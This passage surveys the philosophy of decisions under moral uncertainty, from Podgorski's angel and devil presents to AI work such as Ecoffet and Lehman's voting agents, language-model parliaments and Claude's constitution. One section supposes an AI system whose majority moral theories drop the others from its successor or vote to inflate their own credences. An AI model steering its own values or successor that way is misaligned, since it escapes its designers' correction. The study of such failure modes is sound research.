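Sepielli thinks people have a reason to keep examining hard moral questions, such as the ethics of war, because the answers are uncertain, whether or not their current views are mistaken. In the same way, he thinks, researchers should keep studying whether a nutrient is good for people as long as the evidence is unsettled, even if some of them already hold the right view. If he is right, moral uncertainty affects what people should do in at least one way. Hedden, who argues against an "ought" that depends on moral uncertainty, calls his case tentative and says it is not watertight.

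### The angel's present and the devil's present

Podgorski offers a new argument against all three critics instead of answering their objections directly. In the example, an angel gives Heloise a present and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. In a second version, a devil gives her the present and tells her that something very bad will happen if she opens it. She knows that both visitors are honest and have perfect moral knowledge. She should clearly open the angel's present and leave the devil's shut.

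Heloise then shakes the box and hears a squeal that only two animals make, the azzip and the buzzip. Opening the box will release whichever one is inside. She is evenly split between two moral theories, and theory A is true.

| | Credence | Azzip released | Buzzip released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 0.5 | 1 | −2 |
| Theory B | 0.5 | −2 | 1 |

The extra detail should not change her decision. But she thinks each animal is equally likely to be in the box, whoever brought it. If she ignores her moral doubts and uses the true theory, opening either present has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. She should then leave the angel's present shut, although she knows opening it would be good. A different attitude to risk would not help, because her beliefs about the contents are the same in both stories, and any rule based only on those beliefs gives the same answer for both presents.

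The usual formula for maximising expected choiceworthiness makes the same mistake, since it also gives −0.5 for both boxes. Podgorski repairs the formula by using, for each theory, the probabilities that Heloise would have if that theory were true. If theory A is true, the angel's box must contain an azzip, and if theory B is true, it must contain a buzzip. Opening the angel's box therefore has a value of 1 on either theory, and opening the devil's has a value of −2. The critics cannot make this repair, because it depends on her moral credences.

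They could use only the probabilities she would have if the true theory were true, but Podgorski shows that this leads to strange advice. Huck is almost certain that stealing is always wrong, while his friend Tom is a utilitarian. Tom suggests stealing a neighbour's book that they believe contains all the moral truths. Tom will be delighted if the book supports him and will go on a rampage through the town if it does not. If utilitarianism is true, the revised rule tells Huck to steal the book, because the book will then support Tom. But Huck expects the theft to be wrong and to cause a great deal of misery, so it is hard to see how he could rationally agree to it.

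The critics could instead say that a rational person would already know that theory A is true. Podgorski replies that rationality would then require certainty about every moral truth, which is implausible if ethics is hard. The critics could also say that Heloise would be a fetishist if she cared about goodness as such. Podgorski answers that the angel might have promised her something fair or loyal instead of something good, and few people think it is a fetish to care about fairness or loyalty.

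Harman had already accepted a similar result. An oracle tells Arthur that he is morally required to press a green button. Arthur has terrible moral views, so he concludes that the button must do one of several things that are in fact wrong. On Harman's account, he should not press it. She admits this may seem bizarre, but suggests it seems less so once we remember that Arthur is to blame for his views. Heloise is a harder case because she has no comparable fault and already gives half her credence to the true theory.

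Podgorski's argument is therefore a strong objection to the critics' shared conclusion. It gives less support to the view that people should hedge in ordinary life, because one could accept that moral beliefs matter in the angel case and still deny that Martha's small doubt gives her a reason to order tofu.

### Philosophers outside the Oxford group

Nothing in the three critics' papers suggests that they had ties to effective altruism or AI safety. Several other participants also came to the subject independently. Alexander Guerrero defended moral caution about killing in 2007, and Dan Moller did so in a 2011 article on abortion. Moller, in *'Moral risks' and those annoying reasonable doubts*, traces the idea to Catholic tradition as well as to decision theory. Claire Field discusses Harman and Weatherson's claim that people who make risky choices under purely moral uncertainty do not deserve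 the criticism that a reckless doctor would. Christian Barry and Patrick Tomlin, who devised the examples about Sue, also came to the subject independently.

The Oxford philosophers became part of an argument that others had started, and the early attacks were not aimed at them. Harman names Lockhart, Ross, Sepielli, Guerrero and Moller as her opponents. Hedden later cites MacAskill's thesis, and Podgorski names MacAskill and Ord among those whose formula needs repair and shows how to adapt MacAskill's voting rule.

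Criticism of this kind is good evidence that MacAskill and his Oxford colleagues had joined the philosophical literature. Hedden and Podgorski had to understand the arguments well enough to restate them and find specific faults, and other philosophers could then check whether a repair worked. But the criticism does not show that the Oxford group was right, since philosophers often write at length about views they consider hopeless. Harman says that the whole literature on comparing moral theories rests on a mistake. If so, the group's work was well informed but shares that mistake.

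MacAskill wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry with Tarsney and Teruji Thomas, so it is weaker evidence of independent interest than its place in a standard reference work might suggest. The entry calls the critics' position prominent but reports that many participants in the debate find it implausible.

Recent publications have not settled the dispute. The 2025 articles by Horton and Ross and by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant both propose new ways of acting under moral uncertainty, which will interest only those who think the critics are wrong.

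## How AI research has used the philosophical work

A person who doubts which moral theory is true can put off deciding how to handle that doubt, but the designer of a machine that will make moral choices has to give it a rule before it can act. Since 2013, AI researchers have tried several of the rules philosophers proposed, and some researchers have changed what a credence means.

### Early proposals

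In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson adapted the moral parliament to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. For a single person, they proposed simulating many versions of her, starting from different times in her life and developing in different ways. Some of these versions, rather than moral theories, would be the delegates in a parliament, where they would vote and make trades. Muehlhauser and Williamson also replied to David Sobel, a philosopher who had criticised the view that what is good for a person is whatever a fully informed version of her would advise. These alignment writers had therefore read academic philosophy, but the work they replied to concerned well-being rather than moral uncertainty.

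Kyle Bogosian applied moral uncertainty to machines in a 2017 article in *Minds and Machines*. According to *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), he objected to relying on a single moral theory because moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate, and because a judgement based on just one of many rival theories is unlikely to be right. He recommended maximising expected choiceworthiness instead. Theories that disagree in principle often condemn the same act, however, which weakens his second argument.

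Bogosian gave no algorithm and ran no experiments. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, supplied both.

### Theories as competing learners

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns which actions bring the highest total. Designers normally write one reward function. Ecoffet and Lehman, at Uber's AI laboratory, wrote one for each moral theory and gave each theory a fixed credence. The simplest way to combine the rewards is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, but this requires the theories' rewards to be on a common scale.

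They illustrated the difficulty with a runaway trolley that the agent can divert from several people, say five, towards one. Their version of utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while their version of deontology, a theory based on rules, counts only harm that the agent causes.

| | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −5 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |
| Deontology on a larger scale | −10 | 0 |

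The last two rows represent the same preferences on different scales, but the scale affects which action has the higher expected value. If the agent gives each theory a credence of 0.5, doing nothing has an expected value of −2.5 on either scale. Diverting the trolley is better on the smaller scale, at −1, but worse on the larger one, at −5.5.

Ecoffet and Lehman therefore tried two voting systems that ignore the theories' scales. One of them, Nash voting, is named after John Nash's concept of equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, not his bargaining solution. A separate learner represents each theory, and all start with the same budget of votes. At each step, every learner votes for or against each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. The learners cannot make deals, unlike delegates in the moral parliament,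 but they can save votes for later decisions.

Credence affects the weight of a theory's votes and not the size of its budget, because budgets that grew with credence could make the result depend on how the designer counts theories. Suppose casting n votes uses n² of a theory's budget. If deontology has a budget of 0.4 and utilitarianism 0.6, they can cast √0.4 ≈ 0.63 and √0.6 ≈ 0.77 votes, so utilitarianism wins. If the designer then splits deontology into two versions with budgets of 0.2 each, they can cast 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes between them and win, although both favour the same option. My Favourite Theory has a similar fault, since splitting a theory can change its result too.

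In variance voting, the program calculates the votes directly from each theory's preferences, so no learner can exaggerate. The score of an action *a* is:

S(a) = C₁ × [Q₁(a) − μ₁] / σ₁ + C₂ × [Q₂(a) − μ₂] / σ₂ + …

C₁ is the credence in theory 1. Q₁(a) is the expected total choiceworthiness, according to theory 1, of what will follow if the agent takes action *a* now. μ₁ is the average of Q₁ over the available actions, and σ₁ measures how much Q₁ varies. The method applies variance normalisation to a series of choices. Philosophers had mostly considered one choice at a time, so Ecoffet and Lehman had to decide which choices should set the scale. They averaged the variance over the situations that the agent actually encounters.

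That solution is circular because the scale depends on the agent's actions, which in turn depend on the scale. They constructed an example in which two equally credible theories favour opposite routes. Whichever route the agent takes, the theory that favours the other has the smaller variance, so its votes gain weight and the agent switches, never settling on a route. In their experiments, however, the variances did settle.

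Ecoffet and Lehman also proved that Nash voting becomes variance voting if each learner's votes have to reflect its theory's true preferences. This is a new argument for variance, but it assumes a fixed sequence of situations and a cost that rises with the square of the votes. If the cost were the number of votes, the same reasoning would equalise the average distance from the median. The argument from distance that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord gave for variance has the same weakness. Ecoffet and Lehman's main experiments with Nash voting used the number of votes as the cost because it gave more stable results.

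### The trolley experiments

The agents moved around a small grid while a trolley rolled towards one to ten people. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each agent for 10 million steps, then tested it on 300 ways of dividing credence and 300 values for the number of people.

Under Nash voting, the agent followed whichever theory had more credence, however many people were in danger. Each learner used its whole voting budget on the only decision it would face, so it cast as many votes over a difference of one life as over a difference of nine. When each run contained two trolley problems and the learners did not know how many people the second would endanger, they sometimes saved votes for it. Under variance voting, the number of people always mattered, because a single scale covered every case from one person to ten. A simplified calculation suggests that, on that scale, an agent with equal credence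 in both theories would divert the trolley to save seven people but not six. Setting the scale separately for each two-way choice would have made the number irrelevant.

A second version added a compromise. The agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. The table shows the scores when five people are in danger and the credences are equal.

| | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Average |
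|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −2.5 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |

Diverting the trolley is nearly the best option on both theories, but under Nash voting the agent almost never did it, because a slight lead in credence was enough for one theory's first choice to win. Under variance voting, the agent diverted the trolley when the credences were fairly close. The Nash learners occasionally compromised if they had trained without knowing which theory they were competing against. Ignorance also leads Bostrom's delegates to compromise, since they do not know that the largest vote always wins.

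Variance voting did worse when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that is very bad under both theories, scoring −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never chose this action, but in many cases it now did nothing where it would otherwise have diverted the trolley. The −300 widens the range of utilitarian scores so much that the difference between harming one person and harming five becomes very small in comparison. If the scores are normalized using this decision alone, deontology's preference for doing nothing gets almost eight times the weight of utilitarianism's preference for diverting the trolley.

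The designer could leave the option out, as with Abdullah's migraine application. But Ecoffet and Lehman show that this fix fails if the agent gives even a tiny credence to a third theory that favours doomsday, because the option then has to go back in.

Another version exposed a problem that arises only in a series of choices. To push the man, the agent first had to lie to a guard. The lie is wrong under deontology and doesn't matter in itself under utilitarianism, so lying and then not pushing is pointless under both theories. Yet agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method, often lied and then didn't push. Q-learning valued the lie as if utilitarianism would also control the next step, but deontology outvoted it there. The solution was to value each action by what the agent, guided by both theories, would go on to do.

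Ecoffet and Lehman also considered having an agent choose a moral theory by lottery at each step, with each theory's chance of winning equal to its credence. If a theory with a credence of 0.001 requires shutting down the internet permanently, an agent that can do so at every step has a 63 per cent chance of doing it within 1,000 steps. This is a serious objection to using lotteries for repeated choices, but a weaker one to a person drawing lots once.

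The experiments illustrate the rules more than they test them. The moral theories are a few handwritten numbers, each result comes from a single training run, and where training was unstable, Ecoffet and Lehman chose the plot they thought best represented the equilibrium. The work was still useful to philosophers, because programming the rules revealed the circular scale and the pointless lie. The paper passed peer review and appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021.

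### A successor that drops some of the theories

None of these experiments addressed ensemble stability, the problem that the Boston workshops had left unsolved. The theories with a majority in an AI system may vote to drop the others from its successor, and whether they succeed depends on the decision rule. Suppose theory A has a credence of 0.51, theory B has 0.49, and their scores share a common scale.

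| Successor | Theory A | Theory B | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on A alone | 10 | 0 | 5.1 |
| Acts on both | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A system that maximises expected choiceworthiness keeps both theories, but it would drop B if the shared successor scored only 5 on each. Under Nash voting, A's learner spends its whole budget on the first option and wins. A also wins under variance voting if this decision alone sets the scale, because each theory's scores then become 1 and −1. But if the list also includes a successor that acts on B alone, the shared successor wins under variance voting. Whether the system keeps B can therefore depend on the list including an option that A would never choose.

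Ecoffet and Lehman's agents avoid the problem because people set the credences, and a designer can change them without retraining the agent. But Ecoffet and Lehman hope that future agents will revise their own credences. The learner for a theory might then vote for whatever would raise that theory's credence, and the problem would arise even without a successor.

### Parliaments of language models

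The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks suggested in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that an AI system could simulate a moral parliament and follow the parliament's decisions. He thought this would make catastrophe less likely but would not guarantee good behaviour.

Ouwerx and colleagues designed such a parliament from language models, with delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. One part of each delegate writes an answer, another rewrites the other delegates' answers to suit its theory, and a third scores the results from 0 to 1. The answer with the highest credence-weighted total wins. Ouwerx and colleagues list maximising expected choiceworthiness as a rival method that is hard to automate, but their own last step is very close to it. Newberry and Ord had described that rule as a parliament in which delegates score every option.

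The experiment tested only the scoring. Claude, Bard and ChatGPT saw 40 examples that people had scored on each moral theory, then scored 20 new ones. Their error was 57.3 per cent lower than that of models that saw no examples and gave only a single score. The improvement may therefore have come from the examples and not from the parliament.

In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) had language models debate who should get scarce ventilators. Each of two debates had six personas, such as a disability rights advocate, and the panels differed only in which moral viewpoints they included. This is a parliament in a looser sense, since the personas represent professions and interests as well as moral theories.

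In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) prompted GPT-4o-mini to judge possible actions from five moral viewpoints, including care ethics and social justice. They used the combined judgements to retrain a reinforcement learning agent that had already learned a task. In one task, a robot crosses an eight-by-eight grid to fetch milk, and should soothe five crying babies without waking six sleeping ones. In the other, a car on a five-lane road must avoid collisions and pick up stranded grandmothers.

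In the driving task, an agent trained on simulated human feedback rescued about ten grandmothers and had about four collisions. The agent trained on the language model's judgements rescued more without neglecting its driving too badly. In the milk task, this second agent came close to the ideal but did worse than an agent with a handwritten reward. GPT-4o-mini sometimes went right even after identifying a sleeping baby there and noting that waking it would be wrong.

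Neither task involves much moral disagreement, since hardly any theory implies that one should wake babies. The method of combining the viewpoints also suits moral uncertainty poorly, because it gives less weight to a source that conflicts with the rest. Dubey and his co-authors took it from engineers who merge readings from several sensors, where one that disagrees with four others is probably faulty. But a moral theory that conflicts with the others may be the only one that correctly identifies a serious wrong. Lockhart and his successors weight each theory by how likely it is to be true, whether or not other theories agree with it.

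*MET* (2026) lets the language model choose the method. One of its prompts offers several approaches to moral uncertainty, such as committing to the most defensible theory, choosing the most probable answer, maximising expected value or minimising the worst harm. The model therefore faces Sepielli's problem of choosing a rule while unsure which rule is right. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues instead use "moral uncertainty" to mean how unsure a model is of its answer to a moral dilemma, so a model could be very sure of its answer without considering more than one theory.

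### Credence as a share of the public

The philosophers usually discuss one person's credences. Ecoffet and Lehman also allow designers to set credences by surveying the people affected. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) mostly treat a credence as the proportion of a group that supports a theory.

When the same formulas are applied to people instead of moral theories, some of the arguments for and against them change. Sepielli's objection to Lockhart's equity principle, that nobody can be unfair to a theory, loses force because a designer can be unfair to the people who hold one. MacAskill defended his voting rule by pointing out that moral theories cannot misreport their preferences, but people in a survey can. Someone must also decide whom to survey, which Vishwanath and Slavkovik count among the main problems with basing AI on human consensus.

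Szabo and Modgil also adjust credences to the circumstances. In their example, a firefighting robot in a hospital under blockade can save either a store of insulin or an unconscious patient.

| | Starting credence | Save the insulin | Save the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 3 |

Two-level utilitarians follow rules where they have them and calculate consequences where they do not. The robot has too little computing power to predict consequences well, so Szabo and Modgil reduce the weight of every score that relies on prediction. The second theory's score for saving the patient is the only one they don't reduce, because it comes from a rule. The credences for saving the patient become 0.13 and 0.87, while those for the insulin option stay at 0.6 and 0.4. Saving the patient then scores 2.61 and the insulin option 2.2, so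 the robot saves the patient even though both theories favour the insulin.

They accept this result and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total. But the result depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Subtracting 3 from both scores in the second theory leaves its preferences unchanged, yet the insulin then wins by 1 to 0. The zero point of each scale doesn't matter in ordinary expected choiceworthiness, but it does when different options get different credences. It also seems a mistake to treat a slow computer as a reason to doubt utilitarianism. If the robot cannot predict how long the blockade will last, it should be less sure how many lives the insulin will save, and a utilitarian can take that into account.

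The papers also differ in how much of the philosophy they cite. Ecoffet and Lehman cite Lockhart's book, Sepielli's article on the equity principle, Bostrom's blog post and MacAskill's thesis, but not Jacob Ross, and they thank Toby Ord for comments. Szabo and Modgil cite MacAskill and his co-authors but not Lockhart, Ross or Sepielli. They knew of Ross, because they and two colleagues had cited his 2006 article in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023). *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) lists both Gracely's 1996 paper and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's work on bargaining among its references.

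Dubey and colleagues cite the 2020 Oxford book and Ecoffet and Lehman for the basic idea. For earlier attempts to model moral uncertainty on computers, they cite a book on the ethics of economic competition and a formal version of one of Kant's principles. Judging by their titles, neither appears to be about moral uncertainty, so a citation does not always show that earlier work influenced an argument.

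### Claude's constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document it calls a constitution. Downes (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic declines to assume any particular account of ethics and asks Claude to approach moral questions with the rigour and humility appropriate to factual ones. MacAskill and his co-authors started from the same comparison, arguing that people should treat moral and factual doubt alike, but they used it to support a formula.

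rickmossart, in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*, quotes another passage, on the possibility of trying to have "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions", and asks for firmer guidance. The complaint is reasonable. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days to which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. Nobody has a comparable record of which moral theories turned out to be true.

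Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgement over "strict rules and decision procedures". Maximising expected choiceworthiness, the Borda rule and the moral parliament are all decision procedures, so this preference counts against building any of them into Claude. Relying on judgement also avoids the need for exact credences and a common scale, but makes Claude's moral choices harder to predict and check than those of Ecoffet and Lehman's agents.

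Anthropic gives Claude some firm rules for especially high-stakes cases. It also asks Claude to generally prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other ethical aims, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. If Claude follows these instructions, a moral theory it considers very unlikely should not override them, even if the stakes would be enormous were the theory true. Lockhart, Ross and the Oxford philosophers wrote for a person who must act on her own judgement, whereas Anthropic can also rely on other people to correct Claude.
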